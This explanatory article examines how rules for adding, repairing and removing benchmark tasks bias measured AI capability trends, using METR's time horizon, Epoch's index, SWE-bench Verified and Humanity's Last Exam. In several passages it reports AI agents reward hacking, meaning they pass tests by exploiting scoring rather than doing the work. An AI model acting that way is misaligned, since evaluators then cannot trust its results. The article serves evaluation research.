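# How task inclusion and retirement rules distort measured AI capability trends

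## How a capability trend is computed from a set of tasks

An AI capability trend is a curve that relates a measure of what AI models can do to their release dates. Researchers and policymakers use these curves to describe how fast AI is advancing and to forecast when models will reach a higher level of capability. To get the measure, an evaluator runs the models on a set of tasks, called a task suite, and scores the results. The suite is always a sample that represents a wider population of tasks, called the target task distribution, which might be all the work that professional software engineers do at a computer.

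People who build a task suite keep changing it. They reject candidate tasks, repair faulty ones, add harder ones as models improve, and drop tasks or whole benchmarks (published test sets with a standard scoring method) once the results stop being informative. An inclusion rule is any criterion, written or unwritten, for deciding whether a candidate task enters or stays in a suite. A retirement rule is any criterion for deciding when to stop using a task or benchmark. When these decisions depend on how models have scored, as many do, the remaining tasks are no longer a neutral sample of the target distribution. A trend fitted to them can be too steep or too shallow, or it can have the right slope at the wrong level, depending on the rule and on how the trend is calculated. The two most important measurements here are the time horizon and composite indices that pool many benchmarks.

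### The 50% time horizon

In March 2025, the research non-profit METR introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in units of human working time (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). METR chose this unit because a benchmark score of 60% has no meaning outside its benchmark, and because few benchmarks give useful scores for both GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the models of 2025.

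Their suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, called SWAA, to cover single steps that take one to 30 seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a financial testing tool by writing custom code for graphics processors.

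Each task needs a human time, the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt HCAST and RE-Bench tasks under timed conditions, and its own staff timed the very short tasks. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, such as half or twice as long. Researchers estimated the time for tasks with no usable attempt.

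Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model separately, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

logit P = b · (a − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and P is the model's probability of solving it. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when P is one half. Because the logarithm of time is base 2, each increase of one on that scale doubles the task length. The fit gives two numbers, a and b, for each model. The model is equally likely to succeed or fail when log₂ t = a, so its 50% time horizon is 2 to the power a. The number b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The right-hand side of the formula, b(a − log₂ t), is often printed multiplied out, as a constant minus b · log₂ t. The S-shaped curve of P against log₂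 t is the model's success curve.

For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and b = 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 77% on a 15-minute task, which is two doublings below the horizon and so has a logit of 1.2. The predicted rate falls to 23% on a four-hour task, two doublings above the horizon. The model reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, five times shorter than its 50% horizon. This value of b is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

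Similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, form a family. A large family could dominate the fit, so each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

The trend comes from a second fit, which uses ordinary least squares to draw a straight line through the logarithm of each leading model's horizon plotted against its release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. If the line rises by v doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/v days. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that pace the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

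Level and slope respond differently to the choice of tasks. If a suite contains tasks that are easier for AI than their human times suggest, and this lengthens every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line moves up but its slope doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. They also compared how much errors in level and slope affect a forecast. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assuming a doubling time of 218 days, they extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8. An inclusion rule thus distorts a forecast far more when it affects early and late models differently than when it inflates all their horizons by the same factor.

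The horizon is also defined only relative to a population of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the success curve at human time t as the model's average probability of success over tasks of that length drawn from a specified distribution. The horizon is the time at which this average equals one half, so changing the distribution changes the model's horizon. METR also considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry compared several ways of fitting the curve and concluded that task selection matters more than any of them. About 230 tasks now have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the resulting uncertainty in a model's horizon is often a factor of two in either direction.

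### Composite indices

The second kind of measurement does without human times and places many existing benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such a scale to 1,324 scores, which 179 models had obtained on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them work, now publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its central formula is

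score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is a model's result on a benchmark, between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability, a single number that applies to all benchmarks and is published as the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. When C equals D, the formula gives a score of one half. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The time horizon fit uses the same curve.

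The remaining symbol, α, is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply the success rate rises with ability. Test theory calls the slope of an item or benchmark its discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 points. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model has to gain about 35 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating models of nearly equal capability within a narrow band, but it gives little information about models outside that band.

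Every benchmark has a floor below this band and a ceiling above it. The floor is the range near zero where weak and very weak models get the same score, and the ceiling is the range near the maximum where strong and very strong models get the same score. But on a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is at 25%, the result of guessing, and errors in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models so far have scored near the floor, on the flat lower part of the curve.

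The scale is arbitrary. Predicted scores don't change if the same constant is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is divided by some factor and every α is multiplied by that factor. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A trend in the index is a line through C plotted against release date, so it has a slope in points per year rather than a doubling time. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

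The index is an item response model, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. The time horizon uses the same curve but fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of human time. This makes the unit easy to understand and lets each model's horizon be calculated independently of other models. However, a task can be much harder or easier for AI than its human time implies, and the fit cannot adjust that task's difficulty. A rule that removes tasks of one of these kinds therefore directly changes the success rate at a given human time. An item response model estimates difficulty from AI results, whatever the human time, so removing a task that is hard for AI mainly makes the estimates less precise. This holds only to the extent that one number can describe each model's ability.

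Model scores also affect which models and benchmarks enter the index. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling for guessing and similar effects. This excludes models that score near the floor or ceiling on almost every benchmark. One quality Epoch AI looks for in a benchmark is that models have not yet saturated it, which by definition depends on their scores.

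### The life of a task

A task proposed for METR's suite might be to build a payment processing system that passes a set of automated tests, which would take an experienced engineer about eight hours. The task would be given to an agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and see the results over many steps.

For some time METR paid outside contributors for tasks like this one, and its instructions to them describe the early stages of task development. *Desiderata*, METR's list of criteria for proposals, describes the ideal task as one that takes a professional six to eight hours, has automatic scoring and has no solution on the internet. Assumptions about models already affect the payment system task's chances of inclusion, although nobody has yet scored a model on it. METR asked contributors to favour work that agents can do through code and text commands,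 and it welcomed a check that a current model such as GPT-4 had not memorised the task. Before building anything, contributors could submit a plan like the one outlined in METR's *Specification*, with the prompt, the expected steps, the human time and the scoring method, and METR would tell them whether it was ready to build.

METR's *Quality Assurance* explains the next step, screening, in which a skilled person other than the task's author works through the task with the resources an agent would have. This typically uncovers problems such as a missing file that makes the task impossible or a loophole that allows cheating. Model scores are not used in this step. For very long tasks, METR accepted a shorter check in which the tester reads the instructions, explores the files, describes an approach and estimates the time. A fault in the last hours of a long task is therefore more likely to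 go unnoticed.

Professionals then complete timed attempts at the payment system task, and their times determine its position on the horizontal axis of every success curve. Model scores should not affect this step either.

According to METR's continuously updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation now consists of six independent runs per task. Runs often need restarting, sometimes because a task has to be fixed partway through. Software and staff search the results for reward hacking, in which a model earns the score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the work, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. A model's behaviour therefore determines which tasks are checked again. Someone will inspect the files if a strong model passes a task's tests in a suspicious way, but if a faulty test rejects every correct solution,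 all models fail and the task may be mistaken for a hard one.

Evaluators repair or retire tasks when they find faults in them. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR changed 53 of its tasks, removed 15 and added 73. Of the 53, 27 received a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. METR usually changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring contained an error, or it was easy to reward-hack. These are good reasons, but the resulting changes push scores in different directions. Removing a task that models could cheat on lowers their success rate, while removing one that wrongly rejected good answers raises it. The net effect depends on which kind of fault evaluators notice more often. METR acknowledged that it had updated its pool "without having a rigid selection criteria", and thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution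 of difficulty, producing a somewhat different trend.

Evaluators can deliberately keep model scores out of the early stages. The SWAA developers wrote 71 tasks without running any model, then discarded the five that more than one human tester had failed. Outcome-based filtering instead keeps or drops tasks according to whether models solved them. It can happen at any stage after the first model run, or earlier if task writers try out drafts on a model.

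### Censoring and truncation

Statistics has separate terms for two ways in which a limit can damage data, and they call for different treatment.

A censored case is in the data, but its value is known only to lie beyond some limit. If a model scores 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, its capability is below the range that the benchmark can measure, but the score doesn't show how far below. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero. The zero still rules out high capability, so an analyst can enter it as an upper limit and use results on easier benchmarks to narrow the range.

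Truncation means cases beyond some limit are missing from the data altogether. Suppose an evaluator deletes a four-hour task from the file because no model has solved it. The file then has no record of the task or its difficulty, or of how many other tasks were deleted for the same reason.

Nobody can recover such a task from the remaining data. Suppose the file contains ten four-hour tasks, and the best model solves five. The model's success rate on the original tasks was 50% if there were only ever ten, but 17% if there were 30 and somebody deleted 20 that no model could solve. The remaining rows are identical in both cases, so more runs of the same model on them will not help. The surviving tasks show the distribution of difficulty up to the cut-off and are compatible with any number of tasks beyond it. An analyst can fill in the missing part only with information from outside the file,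 such as a list of rejected candidates, or with an assumption about the shape of the whole distribution.

The usual error bars do not account for bias from removing tasks. METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing task families, tasks and runs and repeating the fit on each. The spread of the results measures how much the horizon varies with which tasks, among those like the ones in the suite, happen to be sampled. The bootstrap cannot draw deleted tasks, so a rule that systematically removes hard tasks shifts the estimate and leaves the interval centred on the wrong value.

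A table of model scores has an empty cell wherever nobody ran a certain model on a certain benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab describes such gaps as missing by design and says their pattern carries information, since newer models tend to be more capable. These gaps are milder than truncation because an empty cell is visible, while truncation removes the whole row.

### A simple model with difficulty residuals

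A small statistical model in which the true trend is known can show which way a rule pushes the measured trend, and roughly how far. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of a task's human time. Let e be its difficulty residual, which is how much harder the task is for AI than its human time predicts, also in doublings. A one-hour task is as hard for AI as a typical two-hour task if e = 1, and as a typical half-hour task if e = −1. Kwa and colleagues found real tasks with positive e. Tasks in which the agent had to work out a hidden function, with a penalty for every probe, were among the hardest for models in their range of human times.

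In the target distribution, e follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 2 doublings for tasks of every length (this σ is unrelated to the logistic function in the index). An AI model has an ability a, on the same scale as x. It solves a task when the task's total difficulty, x + e, is at most a, that is, when e ≤ a − x. When x = a, this cut-off is zero. Half of all residuals lie below zero, so the model solves half the tasks and its true log₂ horizon is a. If a fit on some selection of tasks gives a different value, the selection caused the difference.

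These assumptions are a simplified version of a statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data, and each can be checked against that data.

The first assumption is that success depends on the task and not on luck. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs, each by one AI model on one task, and found that in 83% of the sets the runs all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent draws from the fitted success curve, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved around a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which the simple model leaves out.

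In the simple model, the 80% horizon lies 0.84σ doublings below the 50% horizon, so with σ = 2 it is 3.2 times shorter. The four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured would require a σ of 2.4 to 3.1, but part of that spread comes from errors in the human times. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true task length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 1.1 and 1.5 doublings. Subtracting errors of this size leaves a σ of roughly 1.8 to 2.9. A value of 2 is a round number near the low end of this range, and because selection effects grow with σ, examples that use it are more likely to understate those effects.

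The weakest assumption is that the typical difficulty of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of the time they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian found this close to true over most of the range but saw almost no rise between two and 30 minutes, so the simple model is a poor guide for tasks of that length.

One formula does most of the work in the examples. Suppose that only tasks with residuals below some cut-off c remain. Their average residual is the mean of a truncated normal distribution:

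E[e | e below c] = −σ φ(c/σ) / Φ(c/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of it, which is the share of tasks that remain. The average is always negative because the cut removes only the hardest tasks. A cut-off far out on the hard side, where φ is close to zero, removes almost no tasks and barely changes the average. As the cut-off moves toward the easy side, fewer tasks remain, and they are easier on average.

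If we consider only the tasks that a model with a one-hour horizon solves, the cut-off at each length is c = a − x.

| Human time of task | Cut-off c (doublings) | Share solved | Mean residual of solved tasks | Typical difficulty of solved tasks, as human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 84% | −0.58 | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% | −1.60 | 20 minutes |
| 4 hours | −2 | 16% | −3.05 | 29 minutes |
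| 16 hours | −4 | 2% | −4.75 | 36 minutes |

The 15-minute tasks that the model solves are similar to 15-minute tasks in general. The few four-hour tasks that it solves are unusual because they are about as hard for AI as typical half-hour tasks, even though they take humans four hours. A weaker model with a half-hour horizon would solve 7% of all four-hour tasks, but 42% of those in a suite that kept only the four-hour tasks the first model solved.

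## Dropping tasks that no model solves

When every model fails a task, the task itself may be faulty. The scoring script may reject correct answers, or the instructions may omit something the script checks for. Even a sound task that no model solves adds zero to every model's score, so it doesn't show which model is better. Keeping it also costs money. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model.

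Deleting tasks that no model solves does not change how the models rank. But it raises their success rates, mostly on long tasks, because most of the failures are there. This lengthens the models' time horizons.

### How the deletion bends a trend

In the simple model with difficulty residuals, suppose the best AI model has ability A. An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that this AI model solves deletes every task of length x whose residual e is above A − x. This cut-off falls as tasks get longer.

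A weaker model, of ability a, solves nothing that the best model fails. It keeps all its successes while the number of tasks shrinks, and its success rate at length x becomes

Φ((a − x)/σ) / Φ((A − x)/σ)

The numerator is the share of all tasks of that length that the weaker model solves, and the denominator is the share that survive the deletion. The model's measured horizon is the length at which the ratio equals one half. With σ = 2, models whose true log₂ horizons are A − 6, A − 4 and A − 2 have measured values of about A − 6.00, A − 3.94 and A − 1.37. The best model solves every remaining task, so it has no finite measured horizon.

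The table applies the formula to a best model with a true horizon of eight hours, assuming a steady true doubling time of seven months.

| Months before the best model | True horizon | Measured horizon | Measured doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | – |
| 28 | 30 minutes | 31 minutes | 6.8 months |
| 14 | 2 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.5 months |
| 7 | 4 hours | 17.7 hours | 2.8 months |
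| 0 | 8 hours | none | – |

Dropping tasks that no model solves makes steady growth look like acceleration. The two earliest models have horizons among the short tasks, few of which the evaluator deleted, so their errors are smaller. The model with a true horizon of four hours has a measured horizon more than twice as long as the best model's true horizon. Forecasts usually start from the newest models, which here have the largest errors.

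Real data would give less extreme numbers. Only 28% of 18-hour tasks remain after the deletion, so a horizon of that length would rest on few tasks and have a wide error bar. Real models also sometimes solve a task that a better model fails. The size of the effect also depends heavily on σ. The two-hour model has a measured horizon of 2.7 hours when σ is 1.8 and 7.4 hours when it is 2.9, the low and high ends of the range that METR's data support.

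Deleting these tasks also leaves the suite unable to measure further improvement. Any later, stronger model solves all the remaining tasks, as the old best model already did, so the evaluator can't tell the two apart without adding new tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, simulated a related filter, which drops the tasks that all models solve as well as those that none solve. The simulations used the task lengths and numbers of runs in METR's two public data releases. Zhao estimated a repeated-run parameter, written 1/k, rather than the doubling time. This parameter describes how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. A value of 1 means the risk per minute of human time is constant, a lower value means it rises, and a higher value means it falls. Zhao estimates 1/k by comparing how often one run of a task succeeds with how often two runs both succeed.

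The true value in the simulations was either 1 or 0.5. Without filtering, the average error was between −0.021 and +0.010. With filtering, it was between +0.149 and +0.322, enough to make a constant risk look like a falling one. Repeated runs agree on tasks that models always or never solve, so deleting those tasks makes runs look less alike than they are, which raises the estimate. Nobody can convert these errors into months of doubling time, but they have the same source as the errors in the table. In both cases, whether a task is kept depends on its length and difficulty together. Zhao advises evaluators to "not filter on outcomes".

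### The false ceiling

Keeping every unsolved task can bias the trend the other way. If a task's scoring script is broken, no model can score 100%, however capable it is. METR wrote in a January 2026 note that if broken tasks capped every model's score at 98%, every model's estimated horizon at 99% reliability would be zero.

Broken tasks distort the 50% horizon less. Suppose a share q of the tasks at every length is broken. A model of ability a then solves a fraction (1 − q) · Φ((a − x)/σ) of the tasks, which falls to one half at a shorter length than it would if no tasks were broken. With q = 16% and σ = 2, every measured horizon is 28% too short. The doubling time is still correct because every horizon is short by the same percentage.

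Keeping broken tasks makes the measured trend too shallow if faults are more common among long tasks, which is plausible because long tasks are harder to check. If 5% of tasks are broken near the horizon of the first model in the table and 20% near that of the last, a true doubling time of 7 months is measured as 7.6. Deleting all unsolved tasks makes the trend too steep, and this error is larger. A 20% share of broken tasks shortens a horizon by about two thirds of a doubling, but deleting every unsolved task leaves the best model with no measurable horizon.

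When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tested the effect of excluding only tasks that it considered faulty. Its staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. They judged some failures genuine and blamed others on the task, because the instructions were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. Excluding seven such tasks from the suite of 170 raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, or by about 28%. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, and METR concluded that it was not underestimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relative to GPT-5. That conclusion is fair for two models whose horizons are a quarter of a doubling apart, but the result doesn't show how the exclusion would affect a much weaker model's horizon.

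METR's report hints at how the exclusion would affect much stronger models. To see how long a horizon the suite could register, METR constructed an imaginary composite agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done on it. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours with all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven, a 56% increase, which was twice the increase for the real models. METR warns that the composite is biased upward because it collects every agent's lucky runs and perhaps some cheating. Still, excluding the seven tasks had a larger effect near the top of the range, and an exclusion that raises the longest horizons most steepens a trend. When METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' horizons again changed the most, falling by up to 20%.

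### How OpenAI screened and audited SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is an example of experts inspecting suspicious tasks on a large scale. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report of a bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests then check that the patch resolves the issue and that the rest of the code still works. The projects' programmers wrote these tests for their own repair, so a test may require details that aren't in the report. In one task, users of the scikit-learn library had reported that it ignored a certain setting. To pass, a patch had to print a warning in the exact words that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

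OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the report was and on how far the tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more or reported another major problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% failed the screening overall. From the roughly 540 that passed, OpenAI chose 500, taking as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour and selecting the others at random.

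These criteria did not use model scores, but scores still rose. With the best available agent software, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new set. Part of the increase may come from a shift toward shorter tasks, since 22% of the original tasks were estimated to take more than an hour, against fewer than 10% of the new ones. OpenAI therefore compared success rates among tasks with similar estimated working times. The rates rose there too, most clearly in the two shortest time bands, which OpenAI took as a sign that the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than difficult ones. The comparison does show that shorter tasks can't explain the whole increase. But removing tasks that are possible but unusually hard for AI would also raise the success rate within each band, so the case for the screening depends on the developers'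 judgements. OpenAI thought the process had probably removed too many tasks.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they raised.

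The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular details of the implementation. One task, from the code checker pylint, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the report did not describe. In one task from the algebra library SymPy, the original repair had dealt with three issues and the tests checked all three, but the model saw the description of only one.
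- Another 5.1% had faults of other kinds.

These percentages amount to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading models would already have been within three points of it. In that case, the slowdown was largely caused by this limit on scores.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. OpenAI attributes this to contamination, meaning the model saw material about the tasks during training. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled which release had introduced it. A rule that deletes only unsolved tasks would have kept all 31, even though they were among the least valid in the set.

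### Auditing only the failures

The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. An audit of failures will find tests that reject correct patches but miss tests that accept wrong ones, because those patches count as successes. The 2024 screening had a similar gap. It covered both solved and unsolved tasks, but developers rated only whether tests rejected valid solutions. They had only a free-text field for reporting tests that were easy to game.

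Lenient tests are a problem in SWE-bench. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed for their fix. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something these files do not cover.

Estimates of how often tests accept wrong patches depend on how hard researchers look. *UTBoost* (2025) added automatically generated tests and fixed the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong patches that had counted as correct on SWE-bench Verified, and 11 of the 45 positions in the ranking changed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively. It used language models to write tests for the code that each repair affected, then subtly wrong patches that still passed, and then more tests to catch those patches. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks,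 compared with 2% for *UTBoost*.

Yu and colleagues then retested 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stricter tests. In one Django task, 25 patches handled passwords correctly only if they were already text, and the original test included no other kind. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the average drop across the 30 agents was 14.6 percentage points. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because language models wrote the new tests and judged which trial patches were equivalent to the original repair. Yu and colleagues did include a step to relax tests that were too strict.

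A rough calculation with the top agent shows that auditing only its failures can make the benchmark look almost solved, while auditing its successes too can lower its score below the original. The agent scored 78.8%, or 394 tasks out of 500. Suppose that it had failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty. Removing those tasks would raise its score to 394 out of 418, or 94%. If the stricter tests then reduced its successes to 311, its score would be 74%.

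The same imbalance affects a time horizon. If 10% of tasks at every length reject all answers and another 10% accept all answers, a model solves 10% + 80% · Φ((a − x)/σ) of them. This equals one half when x = a, so the two faults cancel out and the measured horizon is correct. If an audit of failures then removes the tasks that reject all answers but leaves those that accept all answers, the measured horizon becomes 24% too long when σ = 2, even though every task it removed was faulty.

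The doubling time also changes if the mix of faults varies with task length. The closest evidence concerns difficulty, not length. Yu and colleagues found that their method strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. If lenient tests are about equally common at every difficulty, they mainly shift a trend's level. But Yu and colleagues sampled only SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, since a test that no agent passes has no wrongly accepted patches to find. Their comparison therefore leaves out the hardest tasks.

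METR recognized this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, so it called the check "a highly biased procedure" and kept the seven tasks in its main estimate. It corrected the opposite error by rescoring clear reward hacks as failures, which lowered the horizon from 3 hours 50 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. Excluding the seven tasks would have reversed most of that drop. The published figure includes only the downward correction, so it is more likely to understate the model's horizon than a figure that includes both.

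OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit published in July 2026, covered some of the successes. It examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, 34.1% of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault they named most often was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. A parallel review by AI agents under human supervision put that share at 4.1%.

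By then the best model had reached 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks and failing about 144. It must therefore have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken tasks, and an audit of only its failures would have missed those.

### Removals that leave the trend alone

Some rules for removing tasks don't distort the trend. In the simple model, a rule based only on task length doesn't change the success rate at each length, so the horizons become less precise but not biased. A rule that removes tasks with the same kinds of residual in the same proportions at every length multiplies all horizons by the same factor, which leaves the slope unchanged. Deleting unsolved tasks fits neither description, because whether a task is kept depends on x + e.

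Zhao proves that selection also leaves the repeated-run parameter unchanged if a task's chance of staying in the data is the product of two factors, one that depends only on difficulty and one that depends only on length.

Removing tasks without looking at model scores will usually come close to one of these harmless patterns. For example, Epoch AI scores models on the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It excludes tasks that don't run properly there, whether models find them easy or hard. The SWAA developers similarly removed five tasks that human testers had failed.

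Screening tasks without looking at model scores can still bias the sample. If reviewers tend to reject long tasks with unusual requirements, and those are also the long tasks that AI is least likely to solve, the effect will be much the same as deleting tasks that models failed. OpenAI's 2024 screening reduced the share of long tasks. That would be harmless by itself, but whether the remaining long tasks were also unusually easy for AI cannot be determined from the published comparison by length.

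## Admitting only tasks that current models fail

Another common rule removes the easiest tasks. Before publishing a benchmark, its developers run the candidate questions on the best current models and keep only those that the models get wrong. They do this because a question that all leading models answer correctly can't separate those models from each other or from their successors. David Rein of METR, who also worked on the difficult science benchmark GPQA, describes the usual result in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do very poorly when a benchmark is new, and model developers then improve them until the scores approach the maximum.

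The low initial scores are partly a result of selecting tasks that current models fail. This selection causes two separate errors, one in the trend among later models and one in the scores of the models used to screen the tasks.

### The screening behind Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions, 41% of them in mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the questions were selected.

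Contributors first had to get a question past a panel of models. GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. Every model had to fail a question that required an exact answer. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, because models can guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees reduced these to about 6,000, and the organisers and further experts approved the final 2,500 and a private held-out set.

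The organisers applied a second filter after the release. When a model with web search solved a question it had failed without search, they checked the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Scale AI replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool.

| Model | Part in the screening | Score on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | on the panel | 2.7% |
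| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | on the panel | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | on the panel | 4.6% |
| o1 | on the panel | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | none | 8.5% (text questions only) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | none, released later | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none, released later | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | none, released later | 25.3% |

By late 2026, less than two years after the exam's launch, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it as a legacy evaluation. The company's index of model intelligence now uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond instead.

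This screening also lets faulty questions through. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the difficulty check. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 survivors. Later reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full. After two rounds of audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. Some of those official answers may be right, but with this many in doubt, a model that answered every question correctly would probably score well below 100%.

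### Designing tasks just out of reach

Developers can get a similar result without running any model, by writing tasks they expect models to fail. Thomas Kwa, the time horizon paper's lead author, wrote in January 2026 that at METR "we mostly make tasks that models can't do yet", aiming for tasks that models might manage in one or two years. Kwa said most benchmark developers do the same. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa acknowledged "the possibility of selection bias" and didn't estimate its size.

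Whether this selection biases the horizons depends on why models fail the new tasks. If METR simply writes longer tasks, the selection depends only on length and causes no bias. If its staff tend to choose tasks that models fail for another reason, such as an unfamiliar tool, the new tasks are harder than their length predicts, so their difficulty residuals are above zero.

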